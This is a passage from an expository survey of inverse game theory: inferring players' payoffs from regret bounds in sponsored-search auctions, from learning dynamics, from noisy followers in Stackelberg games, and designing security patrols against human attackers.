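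Low regret doesn't determine which equilibrium players settle on. The simulated drivers followed an equilibrium chosen to maximise their total welfare, and the method could not learn this preference. In the extended version of the paper, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) concede that their rationality assumption therefore fails in the routing game, although the method still predicted well.

The extended version also tests the method on real decisions by six hotel chains in Texas to open or close hotels. The method improved on a baseline without features by 6.3%, compared with 2.6% for logistic regression and 4.3% for a method that treated the chains as single decision-makers. All three methods were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so the advantage came from predicting which chain would.

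### How alternative bids bound a bidder's value

A search company that wants to know how much its auctions are worth to advertisers needs the rewards themselves. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, infer them for sponsored-search auctions, in which advertisers compete for places beside search results. In these generalised second-price (GSP) auctions, the company ranks advertisers by their bids multiplied by a quality score. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks on its ad, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept its place.

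The only unknown in an advertiser's reward is *v*, the value it places on a click. Its average profit is *vP* − *C*, where *P* is its average number of clicks and *C* its average cost. The company has a record of everyone's bids, so it can recalculate the auctions as if the advertiser had always bid *b'* while the others bid as they did. Let Δ*P*(*b'*) and Δ*C*(*b'*) be the resulting changes in clicks and cost. The advertiser's regret is at most ε if, for every alternative bid *b'*,

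$$v\,\Delta P(b')\le \Delta C(b')+\varepsilon$$

Consider an invented advertiser with two alternatives to its actual bids.

| | Clicks per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 100 | £102 |
| Always bidding high | 120 | £140 |
| Always bidding low | 70 | £60 |

Bidding high would have brought 20 more clicks for £38 more, so a click's value *v* is at most 1.90 + ε/20. If a click were worth more than that, the advertiser's regret at not bidding high would exceed ε. Bidding low would have lost 30 clicks and saved £42, so *v* is at least 1.40 − ε/30. If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth between £1.40 and £1.90. If we allow a regret of up to £6 per day, the range widens to between £1.20 and £2.20.

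Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs (*v*, ε) that satisfy these inequalities the rationalizable set. It is a version of the feasible reward set in which the observer can vary how much regret to allow. In a graph of ε against *v*, the inequality for each alternative bid rules out all points on one side of a straight line. The remaining set is convex, because any point between two allowed points is also on the allowed side of every line.

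The data can also rule out zero regret. Suppose the advertiser keeps changing its bid and pays £114 for its 100 clicks. The bounds become *v* ≤ 1.30 + ε/20 and *v* ≥ 1.80 − ε/30, which can both hold only if ε is at least £6. If ε is exactly £6, *v* must be £1.60. The advertiser then makes £46 per day, and would have made £52 with either fixed bid.

Nekipelov and colleagues pick one value for each ad by choosing the *v* with the smallest percentage regret. Using a percentage makes large and small advertisers comparable. In this example the chosen value is again £1.60, at which the advertiser earned 12% less than it could have. This choice is a convention, since the true value may be one at which the advertiser made a bigger mistake.

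The choice of ε matters more than these two alternatives suggest. If the advertiser who paid £102 always made the same bid, and a smooth curve through the table's three rows gives the cost of any number of clicks, then an extra click costs about £1.70 at its current volume. Zero regret would therefore imply *v* = £1.70 exactly. Allowing a regret of £1 per day, or 1.5% of the advertiser's profit, widens the range of possible values to between £1.50 and £1.90, and allowing £4 widens it to between £1.30 and £2.10. The width grows with the square root of the allowed regret. Profit changes very little near the best bid, so a bidder can come close to the maximum profit with a bid that suits quite a different value.

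Dropping the equilibrium assumption requires little extra data. With *N* sampled auctions, the estimated set approaches the true one at a rate of (log *N*/*N*)^(1/3) under a mild smoothness condition, compared with *N*^(−1/3) for an earlier method that assumes equilibrium. Halving the error takes roughly eight times as many auctions with either method.

### Nine advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from the search engine Bing. They chose nine accounts from one industry that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, and so probably used bidding software. Each account had many listings, which are ads with their own bids.

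The accounts showed similar patterns. About 30% of listings had near-zero or negative regret. Regret can be negative because an advertiser who varies its bids well can do better than any fixed bid. For the other 70%, regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40%. Advertisers typically bid about 60% of their estimated value per click, and those with more regret bid a slightly smaller share.

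Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that bidding had stabilized on the low-regret listings, while the bidding software was still learning on the others. This is plausible in a market that changes daily, but nobody outside the advertising firms knew the true values, so neither this interpretation nor the 60% could be checked.

### A test with known values

*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) tested the method on data from an earlier experiment, in which 120 people played advertisers in groups of five, with an auction every second for 25 minutes. The experimenters assigned the five players in each group values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click. Half of the groups used GSP auctions. The other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding one's true value is the best policy whatever the others do.

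The players did not converge to an equilibrium. They changed their bids more and more often as the session went on, even under the VCG rule when they had been told their values. Their regret fell over time, but how far it fell depended on their value. In the second half of the session, players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%.

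The low-value players overbid, perhaps because rational bidding would have left them at the bottom of the page. Differences between the players can't explain this, since the experimenters assigned the values at random. The overbidding makes the Bing data harder to interpret, because a listing with high regret may belong to an advertiser with a low value rather than one who is still learning.

Nisan and Noti estimated each player's value as the one that minimised regret, and compared this with equilibrium-based estimates. Under the VCG rule, the equilibrium estimate is the player's average bid, and the two methods were equally accurate, with typical errors of 23.4% of the true value. In the GSP auctions, the error was 25.5% for minimum regret and 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods. Only the difference between 25.5% and 30.6% was statistically significant. All the methods did badly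 for low-value players. In the GSP auctions, minimum regret overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average.

### Using the whole regret curve

The value that minimises regret may be only slightly more plausible than others nearby. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, therefore average over all possible values and give less weight to those that imply more regret:

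$$\hat v=\frac{\sum_v v\,\exp(-\lambda\,\text{regret}(v))}{\sum_v \exp(-\lambda\,\text{regret}(v))}$$

The weights resemble a logit response, but λ here measures how unlikely a player is to end up with high regret over the whole record. The method does not require a model of how the player makes each choice.

In one of their examples, Row gets an unknown payoff *x* from Up if Column plays Left, and nothing if Column plays Right. Down gives Row 9 or 10. Column played Left in 68% of rounds, and Row played Up in 11%. If these frequencies were an equilibrium, Row would be indifferent between Up and Down, which implies *x* = 13.7. The whole number with the lowest regret is 13, and regret rises slowly below 13 and steeply above it. If *x* were 10, Row's few choices of Up would have been mistakes, and its regret would be 0.33 per round. If *x* were 15, Row should nearly always have played Up, and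 its regret would be 0.86. With λ = 3, the weighted average of *x* is 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10.

The estimate depends on λ. The same data give about 8.9 with λ = 1 and 12.3 with λ = 10. Nisan and Noti suggest setting 1/λ to a few per cent of a typical payoff, and found that their method beat the others over a wide range of λ. The table shows the root-mean-square errors for their auctions and for 108 groups of people who played two-by-two games in an experiment by Selten and Chmura.

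| Data | Equilibrium | Minimum regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| VCG auctions | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| GSP auctions | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

Some of this improvement comes from averaging, which pulls estimates towards the middle of the range the analyst considers, here 1 to 60 coins. An observer who ignored the bids and guessed 30.5 for everyone would have had an error of 8.8, lower than the errors of both equilibrium methods in the GSP auctions. Quantal regret did much better than this guess, so its estimates did draw on information in the bids, but its advantage would probably shrink if the true values lay near the edge of the range.

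Averaging also helps less when the data are more informative. In constant-sum games, both players' choices are evidence about the same four payoffs. When Nisan and Noti combined this evidence, minimum regret had an error of 1.66 and quantal regret 1.94.

### When low regret is the right assumption

With a regret-based method, the analyst doesn't have to decide which equilibrium the players have reached. GSP auctions have many equilibria, and unless the analyst adjusted the bids, only 13% of the auctions in the experiment were consistent with the equilibrium that a standard method assumes. Bids made during learning can also reveal values that equilibrium bids would not. In a repeated first-price auction, the bidder with the highest value might settle on a bid just above the second-highest value. That bid shows only that the bidder's own value is higher, but the bids it tried earlier may show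 by how much.

Real bids also offer some support. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, predicted bids on Bing by estimating both what advertisers valued and how they learned. Their regret-based methods outperformed equilibrium-based ones, matched standard machine learning when market conditions stayed the same, and clearly beat it when conditions changed. Knowing a bidder's aims should help most when conditions change, although good predictions of bids don't prove that the estimated values are right.

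The regret approach can fail when players influence each other over time. Suppose two people in the earlier prisoner's dilemma cooperate in every round because each would punish a defection. Each gets 7 per round. A player who always defected would have got 12 per round if the other had kept cooperating, so each appears to have a regret of 5. An observer who assumed low regret would therefore overestimate the payoff from cooperating. This is less of a worry in a large auction, because an advertiser's rivals may hardly notice its bids.

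Newer methods extend the idea to games with more unknowns. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) estimates rewards by minimising the total amount players could gain by deviating. The problem is convex and splits into a separate best-response calculation for each player. In simulated competition between firms, the method remained accurate with noisy and inconsistent data, while methods based on exact equilibrium conditions gave degenerate estimates.

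### Inferring the payoff rule from the way players learn

Nekipelov and colleagues assume that the observer knows the rules of the auction. But an outside auditor may not know how a platform turns bids into payments, or how a city sets its road tolls. In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) try to infer the rule from a record of actions alone. The rule here is a function that gives every player's payoff for each combination of actions.

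To do this, they assume much more about how players learn. Each player keeps a score for every action and, after each round, moves it towards the payoff that the action would have earned against what the others just did:

$$Q_i^{t+1}(a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_i^{t}(a)+\alpha\,u_i(a,a_{-i}^{t})$$

Here α is the learning speed, and *a*₋ᵢ is the other players' actions. The player then gives a logit response to its scores, apart from an occasional random action. A neural network represents the unknown rule *u*. For any candidate rule, the observer can compute the scores round by round and the probability of each recorded action. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as likely as possible, by differentiating through all the learning steps.

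Changes in behaviour provide information that a single equilibrium does not. If α = 1, a stag hunter responds only to what its partner did last. The hunter's log-odds of hunting stag are λ*x* after the partner hunted stag and −λ*y* after the partner hunted hare, where *x* and *y* are the two advantages defined earlier. An observer who knows λ can determine both *x* and *y* from these log-odds, whereas a single QRE gave only one equation for the two.

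An and Du prove the general version of this result for players who respond directly to the others' actions. If λ is known, the observer can determine the difference in payoff between any two of a player's actions, for each combination of the others' actions. As before, a constant that depends on the others' actions remains unknown, and so does the scale if λ is unknown. The record must contain enough rounds with each combination of the others' actions. The proof doesn't cover players who respond to scores built up over many rounds, as the players in the experiments do.

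All the experiments used simulated learners. In games with four players, five actions each and payoffs set by a randomly generated neural network, DIML recovered payoff differences better than a method that estimated a separate payoff for every combination of actions. In games with congestion tolls or subsidies for public goods, DIML was competitive but less accurate than a model that already had the right formula. It also recovered payoff differences well in games with 40 to 300 players whose payoffs depended on how many others chose each action, though its predictions of joint behaviour became less accurate as the games grew.

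DIML did much worse when An and Du gave it the wrong learning settings, such as the wrong λ. Its payoff estimates were less accurate, and it predicted badly how the players would behave if they learned differently. This is partly the familiar problem of scale, but the learning rule itself may also be wrong. Bidders in Nisan and Noti's auctions changed their bids more often as they gained experience, which is hard to reconcile with this kind of learner if its settings stay fixed.

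## A leader who learns a follower's payoffs from its mistakes

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds after seeing it, as when a shop sets its prices before customers decide what to buy. Most observers in earlier sections could only use the play they happened to see, but a leader can choose what the follower responds to. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows that a leader can learn a follower's payoffs much more easily if the follower sometimes makes mistakes.

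### The value of committing first

*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) uses the following game to show why commitment helps. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at once, the leader plays up, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to down, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3. If the leader instead commits to a fifty-fifty mix of up and down, the follower is indifferent between left and right. When the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, as researchers usually assume, the leader gets 3.5 on average.

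A noisy follower changes the best commitment. At λ = 8, a follower facing the fifty-fifty mix plays left half the time, so the leader gets only 2.5. The leader does best by playing up about 29% of the time, which earns it 3.22. The leader has to know the follower's payoffs to find either mix.

### Learning from a perfect follower

Suppose the leader doesn't know these payoffs and can only commit to a policy, see the response and try again. A perfect follower's response shows only which action is best against that policy. This is enough in the game above, where the follower switches from right to left when the probability of up passes 50%. The leader can locate the switch to within 0.1 percentage points in ten rounds by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

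With more actions, the leader's possible mixes divide into convex regions, one for each follower action that is ever best. Letchford and colleagues find the regions by trying random mixes, then trace their boundaries with similar searches. The number of rounds grows as the smallest region shrinks, and a region can be tiny. In *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019) found an algorithm that needs only polynomially many rounds if either player's number of actions is fixed. They also proved that if neither is fixed, every algorithm needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

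In one hard case, a single follower action gives the leader a much higher payoff than the others. The follower chooses it only if the leader spreads its probability almost evenly over one particular half of the leader's actions, and trying a different half doesn't reveal which one is right. With 20 leader actions there are 184,756 halves to try, and with 40 there are about 138 billion. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) removes some unrealistic assumptions from an earlier algorithm, such as that the follower breaks ties as the algorithm needs, but no algorithm can avoid needing exponentially many tries in the worst case.

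*Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (2023) gives a related lower bound, called the "curse of expertise". A follower that always gives its best response prevents the leader from exploring, and the number of rounds the leader needs to learn can grow exponentially with the number of features that determine the rewards.

### An inferior action that matters to the leader

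Wu and colleagues give an example where the follower's mistakes matter more than its intended choices.

| | Follower's first action | Follower's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's first action** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Leader's second action** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

The follower always earns 0.1 less from its first action than from its second, so a perfectly rational follower never takes the first. Against such a follower, the leader does better with its own second action, which pays 1.1 instead of 0.9. But at λ = 8, the follower takes its first action with probability 1/(1 + *e*^0.8), or 31%, so the leader's first action is worth 31.6 on average and its second −29.9. The leader's second action is better only when λ exceeds about 69, where the follower errs about once in a thousand rounds.

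A perfectly rational follower would respond the same way every time whether its payoffs differed by 0.1 or by 0.9, so a leader watching it could not learn the size of the gap. The leader needs to know that size if it later faces a noisy follower. With a gap of 0.9 and λ = 8, the noisy follower would err in only 0.07% of rounds, and the leader should choose its second action after all.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the leader should randomise, giving some probability to its first action. A leader that knows how often the follower errs can do better by always playing its first action when λ is below 69, because the error rate is the same whatever the leader does. It has reason to randomise only to protect itself against being wrong about the error rate.

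### What the leader can recover

Let the leader have *m* actions and the follower *n*, and write *V*(*i*, *j*) for the follower's payoff when the leader plays *i* and the follower plays *j*. If the leader plays each *i* with probability *x*ᵢ and the follower responds with probabilities *y*, the logit formula gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\big[V(i,j)-V(i,k)\big]=\frac1\lambda\log\frac{y_j}{y_k}$$

Suppose first that the leader can see the follower's probabilities exactly. Each policy it tries then gives *n* − 1 independent equations for the *m*(*n* − 1) unknown payoff differences. Wu and colleagues prove that *m* policies are enough, however many actions the follower has, provided the policies are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In the stag hunt, the observer had only one equation per hunter because the partner's mix never changed, but here the leader can vary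 its own mix. The simplest choice is to play each of its *m* actions in turn without randomising, so that each equation contains a single unknown difference.

As in earlier cases, if one of the leader's actions changes all the follower's payoffs by the same amount, the leader cannot learn that amount. This doesn't affect the leader's best policy unless the leader cares about the follower's welfare. For example, a city could learn how commuters choose between routes under each of two toll schemes, but not which scheme they prefer.

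Wu and colleagues assume that the leader knows λ, citing the range of 4 to 16 mentioned earlier for people. The leader needs the right λ to predict the effect of a payment or a fine, but not to predict how the same follower would respond to a new mix of the leader's actions. It can predict that response by averaging the follower's log-odds observed for each action separately. This requires λ to be the same for every action, which is doubtful if people take more care when more is at stake.

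### How many rounds it takes

In practice, the leader sees one action per round rather than a set of probabilities. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, PURE, plays each of the leader's actions without randomising, counts the responses and solves for the payoffs that best fit the counts. To bring the average error in the payoffs below ε/λ with probability 1 − δ, ignoring the shifts that no data can reveal, it needs a number of rounds of order

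$$\frac{m\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower takes any action in response to the policies tried. As in zero-sum games, the rarest action takes the longest to measure.

Wu and colleagues treat ρ as of order 1/*n* for typical players, which makes the bound polynomial in the numbers of actions. But with payoffs between 0 and 1, ρ can be as small as about *e*^−λ/*n*, which is 3,000 times smaller than 1/*n* at λ = 8 and 9 million times smaller at λ = 16. The bound can therefore grow exponentially in λ, though not in the number of actions.

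The effect of λ is easiest to see when the follower has two actions whose payoffs differ by 1. For one leader action, the table shows roughly how many rounds the leader needs to estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.02.

| λ | Follower's error rate | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 43,000 |
| 2.4 | 8% | 5,700 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 120,000 |
| 16 | 0.00001% | 87,000,000 |

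A nearly random follower chooses each action about half the time whatever its payoffs are, so the leader needs many rounds to detect any preference. A nearly perfect follower hardly ever takes the worse action, so the leader can't tell how much worse it is. For a payoff difference of 1, the follower is most informative at λ = 2.4, when it errs about one time in twelve. For a difference of 0.1, as in the example with the 100, the most informative λ is 24. No single λ is ideal for a follower with many actions, because some payoff differences will be large and others small.

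### Making a careful follower less certain

The leader can't change λ, but it can choose policies that make the follower's decision harder. In the earlier game with up and down, if λ = 8 and the leader always plays up, the follower mistakenly plays right about once in 3,000 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, there is a 72% chance that the leader has seen no mistakes and so can't estimate the payoff difference. If the leader instead plays up 75% of the time, the follower errs in 1.8% of rounds. With 1,000 rounds of this mix and another 1,000 of the reverse mix, the leader can estimate each payoff difference to within about 0.05.

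PURE-Exp, Wu and colleagues' second algorithm, automates this. It starts with the leader's unmixed actions. If the follower's responses to one of them concentrate on a single action, the algorithm replaces that leader action with a policy that plays it half the time and follows a randomly drawn mix otherwise. With two leader actions, the policy plays the original action 75% of the time on average. The leader has to collect a reasonable number of responses before testing for concentration, since a single response is always concentrated on one action.

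Wu and colleagues point out that PURE's unmixed policies are practical, because a follower may misjudge the leader's probabilities and an online platform may be unable to change its prices often. However, the leader will often want to commit to a mix once it has finished learning, and PURE never tests whether the follower averages its payoffs over a mix as the model assumes. A follower who distorts probabilities, for example, would respond as the model predicts to unmixed policies but not to mixed ones.

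### From inferred payoffs to a policy

Even small errors in the inferred payoffs can be costly against a perfect follower. The best commitment in the game with up and down leaves the follower indifferent, so a slight error could lead the leader to choose a mix to which the follower responds by playing left. The leader would lose 2. Wu and colleagues measure how much room the leader has to avoid this with the inducibility gap:

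$$\sigma(V)=\min_j\,\max_x\,\min_{k\neq j}\,\sum_i x_i\,\big[V(i,j)-V(i,k)\big]$$

For each follower action *j*, the leader looks for the policy that makes *j* better for the follower than every alternative by the widest margin. The gap is the smallest of these margins, which belongs to the action that is hardest to induce. In the game with up and down, the gap is 1, because playing up makes left better by 1 and playing down makes right better by 1.

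If the gap is more than five times the error ε, the leader can compute the best commitment for the inferred payoffs and mix in a little of the policy that most strongly induces the desired response. With ε = 0.02, it would shift from playing up 50% of the time to 47%. The follower then strictly prefers right despite the possible error, and the leader gives up only 0.03. In general, the leader's loss is at most of order ε/σ. The theorem requires the average error to be below ε/(*mn*) because a single payoff could contain all the error. This requirement is probably stricter than necessary for PURE, whose analysis bounds the error in every payoff separately.

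This guarantee applies when the leader will face a perfect follower. Against a noisy one, small errors change the follower's probabilities only slightly, so the leader needs less of a safety margin. The guarantee also doesn't cover the example with the 100, because no policy makes the follower's first action the better one and the gap is −0.1.

Peng and colleagues' hard case has a positive gap, but with 20 leader actions it is at most one part in 64 million. Noise in the follower's choices wouldn't make this game easy, because the leader would have to detect payoff differences of about 1/8,000 to find the right half of its actions. At λ = 8, such a difference gives a log-odds of 0.001, which takes millions of observations to detect. Trying all 184,756 halves against a perfectly rational follower would be quicker. The results on noisy followers are therefore most useful when an approximate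 answer is good enough. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) examines which errors in the inferred rewards matter most to the leader's plans.

### Results in simulated games

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on randomly generated games, usually with ten actions per player and λ = 8, and averaged the results over five games per setting. They had no access to the confidential data on human choices in security games, and a fixed data set would not have let the leader choose its policies anyway. They suggest that the results show robustness beyond the logit model, but every simulated follower in the reported experiments followed that model.

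With ten million rounds, the error grew almost in proportion to the number of leader actions, *m*. Wu and colleagues say their bound predicts this, but in the bound, the number of rounds needed to reach a given error is what grows in proportion to *m*. With a fixed number of rounds, the error should grow roughly with the square root of *m*. Either the error grew faster than predicted or the range of sizes was too narrow to distinguish linear from square-root growth.

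PURE's error fell steadily for λ from 0.5 to 16. It fell more slowly when λ was small, and varied more between games in the early rounds when λ was large. Learning also slowed when Wu and colleagues gave the follower a clearer best response to each leader action. PURE-Exp improved on PURE for more rational followers, but its performance declined as λ rose further. In security games, where earlier work had shown that three policies can be enough, building the structure of the payoffs into PURE made it learn much faster.

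Wu and colleagues also compared PURE with learning from data that the leader had not chosen. Each method used a million rounds. PURE tried ten policies, while the comparison data came from between 100 and a million random ones. PURE was clearly more accurate, especially when λ was small. They attribute this to having more observations of each policy, but another explanation seems at least as important. Random mixes of ten actions tend to resemble each other. If the mixes were drawn uniformly, they would contain about one-eleventh as much information as unmixed actions about how the follower's payoffs vary with the leader's action, for the same level of noise in the responses. This would make the errors about three times as large, however many observations there were of each mix. For the two largest sets of policies, Wu and colleagues also had to switch to a less reliable optimisation method,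 so those comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of the data.

### Choosing the next policy from what the leader has learned

PURE doesn't account for what the leader earns while learning. In half the rounds of the example with the 100, it would choose an action that loses 29.9 on average. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lets the leader revise its policy after every round and take its own costs into account. The method uses continuous actions, such as quantities, and assumes that the leader knows λ and the form of the follower's cost function but not some of that function's parameters, θ.

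Their first algorithm is only about learning. After each round, the leader finds the θ that makes the responses so far most likely. It then chooses the action with the most Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the follower's responses are to small changes in θ. With several parameters, Fisher information is a matrix, and the leader can maximise its trace, its determinant or its smallest eigenvalue. The second algorithm also considers the leader's expected cost *J*. In round *t*, the leader chooses the action *u* that minimises

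$$J(u\mid\hat\theta)-w_t\,\mathcal H(u\mid\hat\theta)$$

where θ̂ is the current estimate, *H* is the chosen measure of information and the weight *w*ₜ shrinks to zero. The leader thus accepts some extra cost early on to learn more, and later concentrates on keeping its costs low.

Chen and colleagues prove that the estimates from both algorithms converge to the true parameters. If the costs are quadratic, the second algorithm's actions also converge to the leader's best commitment. They don't prove how quickly this convergence happens. They tested both algorithms on one simulated quadratic game with three unknown parameters. After 20 rounds, the first algorithm's estimates varied less than those of a leader who chose actions at random. The second algorithm came close to the best commitment sooner than a leader who only minimised its estimated cost, without exploring, but the two were equally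 good after 100 rounds. The leader who didn't explore still learned because the follower's responses are informative whatever the leader does.

That follows from the strong assumption that, for every leader action, different parameters produce different responses. The assumption holds in the quadratic game because the follower's actions follow a normal distribution whose spread depends on the unknown parameters, so a leader who knew λ could eventually infer them from the noise alone. It fails in the matrix games that Wu and colleagues study, where the responses to a single policy never determine all the payoff differences. In the game with up and down, a leader who maximised the trace would choose a fifty-fifty mix in every round. The follower would play left and right equally often, and the leader would learn that the follower's two payoff differences cancel out but never how large they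 are. The other two measures of information are zero for every mix. A leader in a matrix game would instead have to maximise the information from all its rounds together.

### Followers who think ahead

All these methods assume that the follower cares only about the current round. A follower who thinks further ahead could make mistakes on purpose to mislead the leader. In the game with up and down, the leader's fifty-fifty commitment gives a perfect follower 0.5 per round. If the follower instead played left whatever the leader did, the leader would conclude that left was always better for the follower. The leader would then play up, and the follower would get 1 per round.

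Letchford and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the follower is short-sighted or that the leader meets a new one in each round. The second assumption is reasonable for a shop with many customers, but not for a firm that faces the same competitor every week. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) drops the assumption of short-sightedness and finds that a leader can still learn effectively from a fully informed follower in most games, though the result concerns the average game rather than the worst case.

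## Patrols against human attackers

Police forces and park authorities are also leaders in a Stackelberg game, because attackers can watch their patrols before choosing a target. Researchers call this a security game. They have tested policies for these games on paid volunteers, and agencies have used such policies in airports, ports and national parks.

The defender has *K* patrols and more than *K* targets. Its policy gives each target *t* a coverage *x*ₜ, the probability that a patrol is there, and the coverages add up to at most *K*. An attacker who chooses *t* gets a reward *R*ᵃ if nobody is guarding it and a penalty *P*ᵃ if someone is. The defender gets *P*ᵈ in the first case and *R*ᵈ in the second. The expected payoffs from an attack on *t* are

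$$U^a_t=x_tP^a_t+(1-x_t)R^a_t,\qquad U^d_t=x_tR^d_t+(1-x_t)P^d_t$$

Suppose one ranger team protects a park with two areas. Poachers prefer the north, but an attack in the south would do more damage to the park.

| | Attacker, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Defender, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 8 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| **South** | 3 | −2 | −9 | 1 |

If the team spends a share *x* of its days in the north and the rest in the south, the attacker expects 8 − 10*x* from the north and −2 + 5*x* from the south.

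### Designing the patrol

The first deployed systems assumed a perfect attacker. Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling security staff in 2007 with a program called DOBSS, which Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, describe. For a single type of attacker, DOBSS solves

$$\max_{x,q,a}\sum_t q_t\,U^d_t\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le a-U^a_t\le M(1-q_t),\quad \sum_t q_t=1,\quad q_t\in\{0,1\}$$

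Here *q*ₜ is 1 for the target the attacker chooses, and *M* is a very large number. The left inequality makes *a* at least as large as the attacker's payoff from any target. The right inequality has no effect where *q*ₜ = 0, but where *q*ₜ = 1 it forces the payoff to equal *a*, so no other target can give the attacker a higher payoff than the chosen one. In the park, the team goes north two-thirds of the time under DOBSS, which leaves the attacker indifferent between north and south. DOBSS assumes the attacker will go north, in which case the defender loses 0.33. If the attacker goes south, the defender loses 5.67.

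Pita and colleagues designed COBRA to guard against such surprises. It assumes that the attacker may choose any target within ε of the best, and maximises the defender's payoff in the worst of these cases. With ε = 2.5, COBRA has the defender patrol the north only half the time, which makes the south just unattractive enough to rule out an attack there.

COBRA also allows for anchoring, a tendency to believe that probabilities are more equal than they are. The attacker acts on a perceived coverage

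$$x'_t=\alpha\,\frac{K}{T}+(1-\alpha)\,x_t$$

where *T* is the number of targets and α is the strength of the bias. An otherwise perfect attacker with α = 0.5 would still go north if the team were there 83% of the time, so the defender could exploit the bias by guarding the north more heavily.

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) uses a logit model of the attacker. The defender maximises the sum of *q*ₜ*U*ᵈₜ over targets *t*, where *U*ᵈₜ and *U*ᵃₜ are the defender's and attacker's expected utilities if *t* is attacked. The probability of that attack, *q*ₜ, is proportional to exp(λ*U*ᵃₜ), and a higher λ means a more rational attacker. This objective can have several local maxima, because extra coverage of a target makes an attack there less harmful but also shifts attacks to other targets. The paper's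 algorithm, BRQR, therefore runs a local search from 300 random starting points and keeps the best result.

A fourth design changes what the attacker is trying to maximise. In subjective-utility quantal response (SUQR), which Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, introduced, the attacker gives a logit response to

$$\hat U_t=w_1x_t+w_2R^a_t+w_3P^a_t$$

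This formula adds weighted coverage, reward and penalty, whereas expected value multiplies rewards and penalties by their probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues fixed λ at 1 and fitted the weights to the choices of 33 people in ten games, getting −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty.

The table compares the designs in the two-area park. It includes maximin, which prepares for the worst target whatever the attacker wants.

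| Design | Time in the north | Payoff against a perfect attacker | Payoff against a logit attacker, λ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect attacker (DOBSS) | 67% | −0.33 | −3.00 |
| Near-optimal attacker (COBRA, ε = 2.5, α = 0) | 50% | −1.00 | −1.61 |
| Subjective utility (SUQR) | 46% | −1.16 | −1.54 |
| Logit attacker (BRQR) | 44% | −1.23 | −1.53 |
| Maximin | 29% | −1.86 | −1.86 |

Allowing for attackers' mistakes matters much more here than how the defender models them. The three models of imperfect attackers recommend similar patrols, and a defender who picked the wrong one would lose little.

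### Experiments with human attackers

Pita and colleagues had 218 people play 2,960 games in which three pirates guarded eight doors, modelled on the airport's eight terminals. Each player chose a door to rob. Points ranged from −10 to 10 and were worth 15 cents each. Before choosing, players saw either zero, five or twenty patrols, or the exact patrol probabilities.

COBRA usually did better than DOBSS. In one payoff table, when players saw the exact probabilities, the defender lost an average of 0.33 per game with a version of COBRA and 2.19 with DOBSS. But in another table, where the attacker's near-optimal choices hurt the defender less, DOBSS did significantly better than all the other designs when players saw the exact probabilities.

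The version that lost only 0.33 assumed substantial anchoring even though players could see the true probabilities on the screen. In two of the four payoff tables, it beat a version with the anchoring parameter α set to zero, the value the theory implies when players can see the probabilities. Either people discount probabilities they can see, or α was compensating for some other error in the model.

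Yang and colleagues ran a similar game online, with between 80 and 91 players for each combination of payoffs and patrol. They had fitted λ = 0.55 to the choices of 80 other people. BRQR did significantly better than COBRA in five of seven payoff tables, and the difference was not significant in the other two. In one table, about 10% of players attacked a door with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10. COBRA had left that door almost unguarded because no near-optimal attacker would choose it, whereas a logit model gives every door some chance of being attacked.

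BRQR also beat patrols based on prospect theory in most comparisons. Those patrols assumed that attackers always choose the best target, or one within a fixed margin of it, by their own distorted valuation, so the result doesn't show that people perceive risk accurately. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* combined SUQR with nonlinear probability weights and predicted choices better than SUQR alone, but the weights contradicted the pattern prospect theory predicts.

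A later robust method, MATCH, outperformed BRQR in a comparison across more than 100 payoff tables. MATCH limits the harm the attacker's mistakes can do to the defender, rather than predicting those mistakes. If the attacker gives up one point by choosing a worse target, the defender loses at most β points. With β = 1, MATCH would patrol the north of the park 48% of the time.

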